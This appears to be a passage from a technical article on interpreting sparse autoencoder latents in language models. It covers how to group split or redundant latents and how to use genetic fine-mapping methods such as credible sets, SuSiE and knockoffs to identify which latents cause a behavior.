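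Decoder similarity is also less reliable here than for splitting. If the general part of the absorbing latent's direction is c times as large as the specific part, the similarity between the two latents is c/√(1 + c²). This is 0.71 when the parts are equal, as in the "starts with S" example, but in the real SAE the latent for "short" had a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction. The effect cosine can still reveal the connection. It is 1 for any positive c if the outputs depend on the general direction but not the specific one.

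| Pair of latents | Correlation | Decoder similarity | Causal similarity | Effect cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, which fire together | 0.95 | low | at most 0.96 if the model is linear | depends on the model |
| Two pieces of a split concept, each on 5% of inputs | −0.05 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| General latent and the one that absorbs it, equal parts | −0.11 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 if only the general direction matters |

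### What co-occurrence can still reveal

A correlation of only −0.05 can be strong evidence that two latents exclude each other. If two latents each fired independently on 5% of a million tokens, they would fire together about 2,500 times, so finding no joint firings would rule out chance. If each fired on only 0.1% of those tokens, the expected number would be one, and finding none would be weak evidence that they exclude each other.

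Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use this kind of evidence to find groups. They study concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or age, which models tend to represent along curves or curved surfaces. An SAE may "tile" a curve with latents that each cover a short stretch, so latents for distant stretches rarely fire together. To find these groups, they fit an Ising model, which gives every pair of latents a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two fire together more often than the rest of the Ising model predicts, and negative if they do so less often. Unlike a correlation, it can be strongly negative even for latents that rarely fire. In a synthetic test with 512 latents and known curved shapes, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true groups. Bhalla and colleagues consider this kind of search unreliable on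 real SAEs, because some latents respond to a mixture of things, but they currently know of no better option.

Correlations in a real dictionary are mostly tiny. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, measured them with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two on/off records. If latents j and k fire on Nⱼ and Nₖ of n tokens, and together on N₁₁, then

φ = (N₁₁n − NⱼNₖ) / √(Nⱼ(n − Nⱼ)Nₖ(n − Nₖ))

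The average absolute value of φ was 0.0023 across the roughly 209 million pairs of latents in a 20,480-latent SAE for GPT-2 large. Two latents that split a concept and each fire on 0.1% of tokens have a φ of −0.001, which would not stand out.

Levinson mainly wanted to make latents more independent. He trained a second, small SAE to rebuild the first one's decoder directions, and penalized the first whenever this was easy. The average size of φ fell by 7.5%, from 0.00227 in an ordinary SAE to about 0.0021. But four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215, and the drop is only about 2% compared with those.

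His examples of splitting are more useful for grouping. He compared latents of the ordinary SAE with latents of the jointly trained one on the same text. One latent in the ordinary SAE fired on every use of the word "let". Three latents in the jointly trained SAE split these uses into suggestions ("let's go"), changes of topic ("let me now turn to") and permission. Their φ with the latent in the ordinary SAE was 0.69, 0.49 and 0.44.

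These values fit a nearly clean split. A piece that takes over a share s of a rare latent's firings has a correlation of about √s with it, so the squared correlations should add up to about 1 if the pieces don't overlap. Here they add up to 0.90. For the word "too", the ordinary latent had correlations of 0.71 and 0.80 with two narrower latents, for "excessively" and "also". Those squares add up to 1.14, which is impossible for pieces that never overlap. The two narrower latents must have a correlation of at least 0.14 with each other, so their firing is less cleanly divided than their labels suggest. The "let" example shows how a latent from another dictionary can connect pieces that have little correlation with each other.

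### How often latents share a direction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured redundancy in more than 600 SAEs. They counted two latents as redundant if their decoder similarity was at least 0.7, and repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. These thresholds are far above the background level. A formula that Suvorikova and colleagues discuss implies that any 65,536 directions in a 768-dimensional space have a root-mean-square similarity of at least 0.036.

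Redundancy was most common among dominant latents, which supply the largest average share of an SAE's total activation. The top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners per latent as the average for all active latents (median across SAEs, 95% interval 1.51 to 1.74). This is a problem for attribution because a latent that fires strongly also tends to rank high on any score that multiplies its activation by a slope.

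Zhang and Wang also checked how redundant pairs fire. They compared these with pairs from the same SAEs that had a decoder similarity below 0.3, matched for how often the latents fire. The table gives average shares of pairs per SAE.

| How the two latents fire | Similarity of 0.7 or more | Matched pairs below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always together (each fires on at least 80% of the other's tokens) | 29.9% | 2.1% |
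| One mostly inside the other | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Almost never together (at most 10% of their combined tokens) | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

About a fifth of the redundant pairs almost never fire together, so a search by correlation would miss them. But four fifths of the comparison pairs don't fire together either. Most latents in a dictionary are unrelated, so mutual exclusion suggests splitting only if the latents also share a direction or effect.

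Even then, the evidence is often incomplete. Zhang and Wang had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read new text on which latents from pairs that almost never fire together had fired. In two separate passes, it identified distinct subclasses of a common category in 15.8% of the redundant pairs, compared with 3.3% of the dissimilar ones. In one such pair, one latent fires on "they" and the other on "he" or "she". About half of the redundant pairs had too little text to judge.

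### Latents 41902 and 46571

Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for latents that have nearly the same decoder direction but dissimilar encoder directions and fire in different contexts. In their hypothetical example, an SAE has no general color latent but several that each combine color with some unrelated context. Color is then attributed to whichever of these latents fires.

Their best-documented case comes from an SAE with 65,536 latents for Pythia-160M, a small open model. Latent 41902 fires on "the", and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "their" and "whose". The two latents' decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21. In 192 held-out texts, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times, so their correlation is at most about 0.05.

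To compare their effects, the researchers wrote 20 short prompts, such as "The committee's primary", and measured the logit of "aim" as the next word. They kept the 18 prompts on which both latents were off at the last token. At that token, they added each latent's decoder direction separately, scaled to the same length, and ran the rest of the model. The logit rose by an average of 0.56 for 41902 and 0.61 for 46571, and the cosine similarity between the two lists of 18 changes was 0.94. Two control latents with dissimilar directions, matched for firing frequency, raised the logit by 0.47 less on average.

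This essentially measures the effect cosine, and it supports treating the two latents as one group for claims about what comes next in a noun phrase. It is weaker evidence that they are interchangeable in general, because the researchers chose the word "aim" after an exploratory search and measured no other word. A high cosine is also easier to get when nearly all the changes in both lists are positive.

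Such clear cases may be uncommon. In a separate set of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that only about 3% of redundant pairs met all three of their criteria: similar decoder directions, dissimilar encoder directions and separate firing.

### A grouping procedure

The right measure depends on the claim. For claims about marginal or conditional association, researchers should group latents by the correlation of their activations, because latents that fire together can't be separated using ordinary text. This groups A with B. For claims about the effect of removing or adding a group, they should use the effect cosine. This groups A with C, and also with B if the model uses B's direction in the same way.

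The best way to measure the effect cosine is to add the directions to inputs where both latents are off, as Zhang and Wang did. In the model that apologizes in response to either A's or B's direction, ablating one latent at a time misses most of the effect, but adding either direction to a neutral message produces an apology.

A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, far too many to test by intervention. Researchers can start with the latents that rank high for the behavior, add the latents most correlated with each one or most similar to it in decoder direction, and measure effects only within this shortlist. The shortlist may omit absorbing latents, because their correlation and decoder similarity can both be low. To find them, researchers can take inputs where the concept is present but its main latent is off, and rank the active latents by their estimated effect on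 the output.

The simplest way to turn pairs into groups is to join every pair above the threshold and merge groups that share a member, but this can create chains in which dissimilar latents end up together. For example, two latents that each have a similarity of 0.7 to a third can be at right angles to each other. Complete-linkage clustering avoids this by requiring every pair within a group to pass the threshold, but a single weak pair can then break up a real group.

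Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, tested clustering rules on neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B name state capitals. For each pair of neurons, they computed the similarity between the input words that activate them, a, and between the outputs they promote, b. They set negative values to zero and took the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is high only if both similarities are high. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. They then used spectral clustering, which looks for sets with strong links within them and weak links between them.

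With 64 clusters, 0.0% of pairs within a cluster had fully opposing effects on the outputs, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard method. The clusters were also much more even in size. They were still not well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers had to choose the number of clusters. Their rule also gives two neurons a similarity of zero if they never appear in the analysis of the same prompt. Applied to latents, it would separate A from C unless some prompt contained both kinds of complaint.

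No threshold is right for every dictionary. A reasonable way to set one is to compute the same measure for control pairs that have similar firing rates but no known connection, then pick a value that few of them reach. Repeating the analysis with a lower and a higher threshold shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

Finally, researchers should fix the groups before testing them, and test them on different documents. If they choose latents for their large effects in a sample, the group's effect in that sample will be overstated, partly because some of those effects were large by chance. They should split the data by document because neighboring tokens are not independent. Suvorikova and colleagues select the latents that contribute most to a difference on half of their documents, then estimate the contributions on the other half. Decoder directions are an exception because they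 do not depend on the text. Activation similarity does, so the documents used for grouping should be of the same kind as those the claim is about.

### Grouping by hand into supernodes

Before these automated methods, researchers mostly formed groups by judgment. In the Anthropic study *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw attribution graphs, which show how a model's internal units influence each other and the output on one prompt. The units come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of some of the model's layers. Because a graph can contain hundreds of units, they merge those with similar roles into "supernodes".

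In one prompt, the model completes the acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" by writing "DAG" after an N. Three units fire on the word "Digital", each responding to different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three units promote the same later units, so the researchers treat them as one. The same three might not belong in one group on a prompt about digital cameras.

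Ameisen and colleagues group units into supernodes by context, by effect on the output or by connections, depending on the claim. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to influence later units in the same direction. They tried clustering by decoder direction and by connections, but no automated method produced all the groups they needed. They test supernodes by intervening on all members at once.

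Because of this flexibility, two researchers may group the same latents differently. Someone who adjusts the groups until the graph makes sense has used the same prompt to form the hypothesis and to support it. Ameisen and colleagues say grouping latents is laborious and probably loses information. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, quotes an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person.

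Supernodes are also hard to reuse across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no unit that was active on all of them. A supernode for "say during" would therefore have different members on different prompts. A group meant to support a claim about a behavior in general has to include latents that are inactive on some of the prompts.

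Language models can now do much of the sorting. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5 mini reads descriptions of the 50 most influential units, forms groups, and then assigns the rest in batches. It is instructed to leave weak or irrelevant units ungrouped and to keep units for a concept apart from units that promote or suppress the matching word. On 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as finding the state before naming its capital, the procedure recovered a group for that step in 97. This saves time, but grouping by description can fail when a description is incomplete, as any label can be. The latent for "short" would be left out of the "starts with S" group if its description mentioned only the word.

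Interventions can check groups from any source. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each group with a control set of the most influential units, chosen without regard to meaning but matched to the group's total influence. If the control set does just as well, the effect comes from the units' influence and not from the grouping.

### Signs that a group is too wide or too narrow

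Opposite effects within a group are the clearest sign that it is too wide. If half the members make an apology more likely and half make it less likely, ablating them all may change nothing, so the group would look irrelevant even though every member matters. Other signs are a pair of members with low similarity on the chosen measure, one cluster that contains a large part of the dictionary, and a label that covers every member only by using "or". Whether a group is too wide can also depend on the claim. A and B, for example, may belong together for a claim about association but not for one about an intervention.

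A group is probably too narrow if the concept is present and the behavior occurs, yet no member fires. Researchers can check this by labeling a sample of inputs for the concept and counting how many activate at least one member. A group with latent A alone would miss every delivery complaint that quotes an order number, and adding C would fix this. The group may also be too narrow if an excluded latent passes the threshold with most members, or if adding the next candidate clearly improves a classifier for the concept. In the first-letter study, latents after the second added almost nothing in a typical split, which suggests stopping at two. The classifier test works for splits with a few large pieces, but an absorbing latent that fires on a single word hardly changes the score, even if it accounts for the model's whole answer on that word.

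## Compute a credible set of latents

Researchers usually rank a shortlist of candidate latents, but a ranking doesn't show how firmly the data support the order. In the support example, latent A could be far ahead of latent B or barely ahead. Geneticists deal with this by computing a credible set, a list of candidates with a stated probability of containing a true cause.

### How geneticists narrow down a cause

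A genetic variant is a place where people's DNA differs. To find variants that affect a trait such as cholesterol level, geneticists regress the trait on each variant in turn, using data from many people. They divide each estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-score. A z-score far from zero indicates a clear association.

Geneticists call the correlation between neighboring variants linkage disequilibrium, and it gives large z-scores to the neighbors of a variant that affects the trait as well as to the variant itself. Fine-mapping is the statistical search for the variant responsible. In *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) note that typical studies contain many pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99, and some that are perfectly correlated.

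The same calculations work for latents if prompts replace people, activations replace variants, and a score for the behavior replaces the trait. For the support model, each customer message is one observation, and the outcome is the log-probability of an apology.

### Three meanings of "credible set"

Geneticists have used the term in three ways, which differ once there is more than one cause.

| Assumption or aim | What the set contains, with 95% probability | Drawback |
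|---|---|---|
| There is only one cause | that cause | misleading if there are several |
| Find every cause | all the causes | may need almost every candidate |
| Find a cause for each detectable effect | at least one cause | needs several sets to describe several causes |

The oldest version assumes a single cause. *Evaluating the Performance of Fine-Mapping Strategies at Common Variant GWAS Loci* tested what can happen when that assumption fails by simulating 1,000 stretches of DNA with two equally strong causes and analyzing them as if there were one. In 30.5% of the simulations, the 95% set had fewer than ten variants and contained at least one cause. Only 5.2% produced a set that small with both causes.

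Wang and colleagues argue that identifying a set that contains all the causes requires strong assumptions. Without them, finite data can never rule out that every variable has a tiny effect, so only the full set of variables would be sure to contain every cause.

They therefore require only that a set contain at least one variable with a nonzero effect, and aim to report as many such sets as the data support, each as small as possible. *Multi-ancestry colocalization approaches* compares two programs that follow different definitions. For a stretch of DNA with two causes, SuSiEx returns two sets that each capture one cause, while MsCAVIAR is designed to return one set that contains both. The "at least one" definition is attainable because it implies nothing about the variables left out, so a latent that appears in no credible set may still have an effect.

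### Two pairs of identical variables

Wang and colleagues explain their goal with an example of four variables. Variables 1 and 2 are identical, variables 3 and 4 are identical, and the two pairs are uncorrelated. Only variables 1 and 4 affect the outcome. Enough data can establish that 1 or 2 has an effect and that 3 or 4 has an effect, but no amount can show which variable in each pair is responsible. The right report is therefore two credible sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

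Most standard methods give a different answer. The lasso, a form of regression that favors few nonzero coefficients, adds a penalty proportional to |b₁| + |b₂| + …, where b₁ is the coefficient of variable 1. Since variables 1 and 2 are identical, the predictions depend only on b₁ + b₂, and so does the penalty as long as both coefficients have the same sign. Every such way of dividing the effect between the two variables therefore scores equally well, and the software's choice is arbitrary. *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses* (Kollipara, Maiti and colleagues, 2026) notes that when variables are highly correlated but not identical, the lasso tends to select just one. The elastic net, a relative of the lasso, selects all four variables. Methods that control the false discovery rate for individual variables select none.

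A Bayesian analysis with a prior that favors few effects correctly gives a probability of about 25% to each of the combinations {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. But researchers often report only each variable's posterior inclusion probability (PIP), the probability that its effect is nonzero. Here all four PIPs are 0.5, as they would be if the only possibilities were {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each with a probability of 50%. So the PIPs alone don't show that the outcome needs one variable from each pair.

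### Single-effect regression

The calculation is simplest if exactly one latent affects the outcome. Single-effect regression then gives the probability that this is latent j.

A researcher regresses the outcome on latent j alone and gets an estimated effect b̂ with sampling variance s², so z = b̂/s. If the latent has no effect, b̂ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². If it has one, the model assumes that the effect itself comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance W, so b̂ has variance W + s². The Bayes factor is the density of the observed b̂ in the second case divided by its density in the first:

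BFⱼ = √(s² / (W + s²)) × exp[(b̂²/2)(1/s² − 1/(W + s²))]

This becomes simpler with r = W/(W + s²), the share of the estimate's expected variance that comes from real effects instead of sampling error:

BFⱼ = √(1 − r) × exp(rz²/2)

Multiplying each Bayes factor by the latent's prior probability πⱼ and dividing by the total gives the latent's weight:

αⱼ = πⱼBFⱼ / (π₁BF₁ + π₂BF₂ + …)

With a single effect, this weight is the latent's PIP. To form a 95% credible set, the researcher sorts the latents from highest to lowest weight and adds them to the set in that order until their weights sum to at least 0.95.

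The correlations between latents don't appear in these formulas. They matter because correlated latents get similar z-scores.

Geneticists know roughly how large effects usually are, which helps them choose W. For example, *Genome-wide association and epidemiological analyses reveal common genetic origins between uterine leiomyomata* uses W = 0.04 for effects on the log-odds of disease, which assumes that 95% of effects multiply the odds by between 0.68 and 1.48. There is no such convention for latents, but Wang and colleagues show how to estimate W from the data.

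### The set for the support model

Suppose the researcher scores 1,000 messages, this time including some that quote an order number. Latents A, B, C and D have z-scores of 6.0, 5.8, 2.0 and 0.5. All four have the same prior probability and the same r, 0.9. They would share the same r if the researcher first scaled their activations to equal variance.

| Latent | z-score | rz²/2 | Bayes factor | Weight |
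|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, delivery complaint | 6.0 | 16.20 | 3,430,000 | 0.74 |
| B, angry tone | 5.8 | 15.14 | 1,190,000 | 0.26 |
| C, order number quoted | 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.9 | 0.0000004 |
| D, mentions a weekday | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.00000008 |

A's weight is below 0.95, so the 95% credible set is {A, B}, with the data favoring A by about three to one. The set stays the same as r increases from 0.5 toward 1, because A's weight only rises from 0.64 toward 0.76. With r at 0.9, B would drop out only if its z-score were below about 5.4.

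The weights add up to 1 even if no latent has an effect. If all four z-scores were close to zero, the latents would have similar weights and the set would contain all four. To avoid over-interpreting such a set, researchers can include "no effect" as a candidate with its own prior probability.

### More prompts

A z-score grows with the square root of the number of observations, so with 4,000 messages instead of 1,000, the expected z-scores for A and B are 12.0 and 11.6. The sampling variance falls to a quarter of its earlier value, which raises r from 0.90 to 0.97. A's weight is then 0.99, and the credible set is {A}.

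The number of prompts needed depends mostly on how correlated the candidates are. If A is the true cause and its correlation with B is ρ, B's expected z-score is ρ times A's. For r close to 1, A's weight reaches 0.95 when A's z² exceeds B's by 2 × ln 19, or about 5.9. The table ignores chance variation and assumes, as before, that 1,000 messages give A a z-score of 6.

| Correlation between A and B | z-score A needs | Messages needed |
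|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.8 | 1,700 |
| 0.99 | 17 | 8,200 |
| 0.999 | 54 | 82,000 |
| 1 | none is enough | none is enough |

Geneticists can rarely recruit 82 times as many people, but researchers can often afford to run a language model on 82,000 prompts. They can also write prompts that break the correlation. Uncertainty from small samples is therefore much less of a problem for latents than for variants. But the extra prompts don't test the assumptions behind the calculation, and A's weight can approach 1 even if an assumption is wrong.

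### SuSiE, for several effects

Wang and colleagues extended single-effect regression to several causes with a model called SuSiE, short for "sum of single effects". It is a linear regression, y = Xb + e, in which y lists the outcomes, X contains the activations, b contains the coefficients and e is noise. The coefficients are a sum of L parts:

b = b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L

Here each part is a whole list of coefficients, exactly one of which is nonzero. The researcher chooses L as an upper limit on the number of effects. Fitting the model takes a simple loop:

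1. Set all L parts to zero.
2. For one part, subtract the predictions of all the other parts from the outcomes.
3. Run single-effect regression on what remains. This gives every latent a weight and an estimated effect, which is r times its ordinary regression estimate.
4. Multiply each latent's weight by its estimated effect, and use the results as the new coefficients for that part.
5. Do the same for the other parts, then go around again until the results stop changing.

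At the end, each part has its own weights and so its own credible set. If αₗⱼ is the weight of latent j in part l, the overall PIP of latent j is 1 − (1 − α₁ⱼ)(1 − α₂ⱼ)…(1 − α_Lⱼ).

In the four-variable example, suppose variable 1 has the larger effect. The first part gives variables 1 and 2 weights of about 0.5 each. The loop then subtracts half the effect through each variable, which removes the whole effect because the two are identical. The second part gives variables 3 and 4 weights of about 0.5 each, so the two credible sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Older stepwise methods would have picked one variable from each pair. Unlike most simple stepwise methods, SuSiE also recomputes its early weights after finding later effects.

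The loop approximates the exact Bayesian answer. It treats the L parts as independent given the data, and it can occasionally settle on a poor solution. The R package susieR, documented in *Sum of Single Effects Linear Regression* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), has an optional refinement step for such cases.

Researchers can also run SuSiE from z-scores and a table of correlations. *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model* (Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues, 2022) shows that this gives the same result as the full data if the correlations come from the same observations and the researcher also supplies the sample size. A researcher studying many behaviors on one set of prompts could therefore compute the correlations for a shortlist of latents once and reuse them. Correlations from other text, such as ordinary web pages, could be wrong for customer messages. The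 paper also shows that even one wrongly coded variant can make fine-mapping inaccurate.

### The purity filter

If L is larger than the number of detectable effects, the extra parts have no effect left to fit and spread their weight over many variables, so their credible sets can contain most of the candidates. Wang and colleagues discard any set whose purity, the smallest absolute correlation between any two members, is below 0.5. With this filter, L = 10 worked well in simulations with one to five true effects. susieR uses L = 10 and the 0.5 threshold by default.

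The exact threshold made little difference in their genetic data, because most sets had a purity above 0.95 or below 0.05. Other geneticists have chosen very different values; for example, *Genetic association and machine learning improve the prediction of type 1 diabetes* uses 0.01.

The set {A, B} easily passes with a purity of 0.95. In the benchmark by Kollipara and colleagues, SuSiE was among the best methods at avoiding false discoveries when variables were correlated, but the lasso had a slightly better F-score, which also counts missed variables. Such a measure may count an unresolved pair as a miss, even when leaving the pair unresolved is correct.

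### Has anyone tried this on latents?

No published work appears to use SuSiE on SAE latents as of December 2026. The closest work is CUTTIE, a method for finding which units of a neural network carry information about an outcome. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that predicts the activity of DNA in zebrafish embryos.

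CUTTIE arranges the units of a layer in a tree, with strongly correlated units on nearby branches. It tests whether the whole layer carries information about the outcome, then moves down to smaller clusters, and stops on any branch where a test is not significant. Each test checks whether a cluster still helps predict the outcome given all the other units in the layer. Smaller clusters have stricter thresholds. In a layer of 100 units, the threshold is 5% for the whole layer, 0.5% for a cluster of ten and 0.05% for a single unit. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5% if the individual tests are valid.

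The result is a set of clusters, without a probability for each member. In genetic simulations, Wang and colleagues found that an earlier form of hierarchical testing could considerably overstate the uncertainty about which variables matter. A tree built from correlations would also put A and C on different branches. The case for using SuSiE on latents therefore depends on how well its assumptions fit them.

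### The true cause must be a candidate

The weights sum to a fixed total, so if the true cause isn't on the list, other candidates get its share. *Fine Mapping of Type 2 Diabetes Susceptibility Loci* states that single-cause credible sets rest on two assumptions, that there is only one cause and that it is on the list.

Geneticists can come close to meeting it, because they can measure or infer most of the common variants in a stretch of DNA. *Discovery and Fine-Mapping of Glycaemic and Obesity-Related Trait Loci Using High-Density Imputation* used a denser reference panel to infer more variants, and the leading variant changed at 29 known locations. At the gene *GCKR*, the previously reported variant had a probability of 2.6% for one trait, while the new one had 93.5%.

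A dictionary of latents may not contain the cause of a behavior, which could instead be in the SAE's reconstruction error, in another layer, or in a feature that the SAE mixes into several latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a feature while the matching latent almost never fires, because only a limited number of latents can be active at once and others usually take those places. A regression can't estimate the effect of a latent that never fires, because its activation doesn't vary.

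In the support example, suppose the real cause is a feature U that has no latent of its own and whose correlation is 0.90 with A and 0.87 with B. If U's z-score would have been 6.67, the expected z-scores for A and B are 6.0 and 5.8, the values in the example. With four times as many messages, A's weight would rise to 0.99, although A has no effect. If the researcher could add U to the original list, U would get a weight of 0.97 and A's weight would fall from 0.74 to 0.02.

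Researchers can reduce this risk by adding candidates for what the SAE leaves out, such as the size of the reconstruction error along a direction that affects the output. They can never be sure the list is complete, so they always need to check a credible set of latents by intervention.

### Few effects, and one cause per set

SuSiE works best when there are only a few detectable effects, but a behavior may depend on many latents. In the language task of Guo and colleagues, a statistical importance measure selected 39 latents in one model, though some had little effect when ablated. L can be set to 50, since computing time grows only in proportion to L, but many effects may be too weak to detect individually. susieR has options that model these small effects as a shared background instead of treating them as noise.

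The assumption that each part has one nonzero coefficient is more doubtful. In genetics, a variant can correlate with a cause just because people inherit the two together, so it's natural to treat the members of a credible set as alternative candidates for a single cause. Correlated latents may instead jointly cause the behavior, since each adds its own direction to the model's activation.

Suppose A and B contribute equally to the log-probability of an apology. The set {A, B} is still correct, because it contains at least one cause. But the weights of 0.74 and 0.26 would suggest that only one of the latents has an effect, when both do. B's separate effect would be hard to detect, because its z-score is only about 1 once A is in the regression, and raising it to 5 would take nearly 30 times as many messages. Researchers should therefore not take {A, B} to mean "A or B but not both".

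### Linear responses and independent observations

SuSiE assumes that the outcome rises in proportion to each activation. A language model's later layers are not linear, so SuSiE can favor the wrong latent. For example, suppose latent A's activation is 0, 1 or 4, equally often, and the output is 0, 1 or 1 because the response levels off. Latent B has no effect, but its activation is 0, 1 and 1 on the same messages. B's correlation with the output is 1, while A's is only 0.69, so with enough data SuSiE would give B almost all the weight. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with transformed activations, such as on/off values or square roots.

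The noise also differs from noise in genetics. Running a model twice on the same prompt gives essentially the same log-probability, so the "noise" is everything else in the prompt that affects the output, and it may be related to the candidates.

Neighboring tokens are also not independent observations. Suppose a researcher records four tokens from each message, and all four have the same activations and outcome. The regression would treat them as four times as much data and double every z-score. The credible set would shrink from {A, B} to {A}, with a weight of 0.99, although the researcher had learned nothing new. Four slight rewordings of each message could have nearly the same effect. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid the problem with tokens by averaging over each document and treating documents as the independent observations. A researcher who uses SuSiE could likewise average over each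 message and use one row of data per message.

### What happens to split latents

Latents A and C share a decoder direction, but their z-scores differ because C fires less often. If A fires on 20% of messages, C fires on 2.5%, and their effects are equal, C would have a z-score of about 2 when A's is 6.

SuSiE can give two different results for C, depending on the amount of data. After the loop subtracts A's effect, C's z-score rises from 2.0 to about 2.5, because C never fires on the messages where A does. Its Bayes factor is then about 5. A latent with no effect has an average Bayes factor of 1, so in a shortlist of 100 candidates C would get a weight of about 5%, and the researcher would not report it.

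With four times as many messages, C's z-score after the subtraction is about 5 and its Bayes factor is about 26,000. C then has a weight above 0.99 in its own credible set. The researcher would report {A} and {C} as two causes, even though the model may respond to a single direction that the SAE split.

A set containing both latents would describe the model better, but the purity filter would reject it because the correlation between A and C is only −0.08.

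Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would keep this set, but it would still drop a set of two pieces that each fire on 0.1% of messages, because their correlation is −0.001. It could also keep sets of unrelated latents. When no correlations are available, susieR has another filter that drops a set only if its weight is spread over too many variables. By default, the limit is equivalent to about 100 variables, or a tenth of all the variables if that is more. This filter could keep a set of two uncorrelated latents, but it wouldn't make SuSiE put A and C in the same set.

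### Group-level candidates

The better repair is to decide before the analysis that A and C are one candidate. Because they share a direction, the sum of their activations is the total amount of that direction added. The z-score of the sum follows from the two z-scores and the standard deviations of the activations. If both latents have an activation of 1 when they fire, these are 0.40 for A, 0.156 for C and 0.418 for the sum:

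z = (0.40 × 6.0 + 0.156 × 2.0) / 0.418 ≈ 6.5

If the merged candidate replaces A and C, it gets a weight of 0.98, and B's weight falls from 0.26 to 0.02. The 95% credible set then contains only the merged candidate. The extra evidence comes from messages that quote an order number, where C is on and B is mostly off. Merging the pieces of a split concept can therefore also help separate the concept from its correlates.

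A plain sum of activations would be wrong for an absorbing latent, because only part of the latent's direction belongs to the general concept. The researcher can multiply each activation by the latent's cosine similarity with the concept's direction before adding. Latents 6510 and 1085 from the first-letter study would then contribute about equally to the sum, because 1085's stronger activation makes up for its lower similarity.

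If the members may have different effects, the researcher can keep their coefficients separate but make the model select them together. *Computationally efficient segmentation for non-stationary time series with oscillatory patterns* (2026) does this for pairs of variables. Each pair has two coefficients but a single indicator, so the model includes both variables or neither. In the support example, this gives the pair {A, C} a weight of about 0.93 against B, less than the merged candidate's 0.98, because it takes more evidence to favor a model with two free coefficients.

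### Better priors and other kinds of outcome

Equal prior probabilities leave out what the researcher already knows about the latents. Geneticists sometimes give more weight to variants in stretches of DNA with a known function. For latents, gradient estimates from a separate set of prompts could serve the same purpose. If these estimates made B four times as likely as A before the regression, A's weight would fall from 0.74 to 0.42. The set would still be {A, B}, but B would have slightly more weight than A.

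Linear regression is a poor fit if the outcome is whether the model apologized. In *Bayesian Variable Selection in a Cox Proportional Hazards Model*, Yang, Tayeb and colleagues (2025) adapted SuSiE to data on the time until an event, such as a diagnosis. They replaced the linear regression inside the loop with a regression suited to such data, and they say the same approach would work with logistic regression, which is designed for yes/no outcomes.

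Yang and colleagues could not prove that the modified loop always converges or that it optimizes a particular objective, as the linear version does, though it generally converged in practice. They also found that a more careful approximation to the Bayes factor was more accurate than the formula based on z-scores alone. Feeding z-scores from the nonlinear regressions into the linear version of SuSiE gave considerably worse results. Researchers who have access to the model's log-probabilities can often avoid the problem by using those as the outcome, since they vary continuously and contain more information than a single yes or no.

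## Test groups of latents with knockoffs

Knockoffs avoid SuSiE's assumption that the behavior responds linearly to the latents' activations. They are synthetic copies of the latents, used as negative controls. A researcher reports a latent only if it predicts the behavior clearly better than its own copy does. This limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false, no matter how the behavior depends on the latents. But the researcher has to know the distribution of the latents' activations, which is difficult for SAEs.

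### The exchange property

Candès and colleagues call their version model-X knockoffs because it needs a model of the variables X but not of how the outcome Y depends on them. The researcher generates a knockoff X̃ⱼ for each latent's activation Xⱼ using only the activations, so the knockoffs contain no information about the behavior Y beyond what the real latents contain.

The knockoffs must also have an exchange property: swapping any of the latents with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. With three latents, swapping the second and third gives this requirement:

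(X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃) has the same distribution as (X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃)

In the support model that uses only A's direction, B correlates with apologies without affecting them. If the researcher made a control for B by shuffling its activations among the messages, the shuffled copy would have no correlation with A or with apologies, so B would look important by comparison. A knockoff of B must keep B's 0.95 correlation with A, so it has the same misleading correlation with apologies.

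The exchange property fixes every correlation except the one between a latent and its own knockoff, which we write as 1 − sⱼ. An exact copy (sⱼ = 0) has the exchange property but is useless as a control, because nothing distinguishes it from the original. We therefore want sⱼ to be as close to 1 as possible.

There is a simple recipe if the activations follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let Σ be the latents' correlation matrix, with each latent scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let S be the diagonal matrix of the values sⱼ. For each message, the researcher draws the knockoffs from a normal distribution with

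mean X − XΣ⁻¹S and covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

For variables with other distributions, this recipe still matches the means and correlations, but the knockoffs it produces have the exchange property only approximately. They are called second-order knockoffs.

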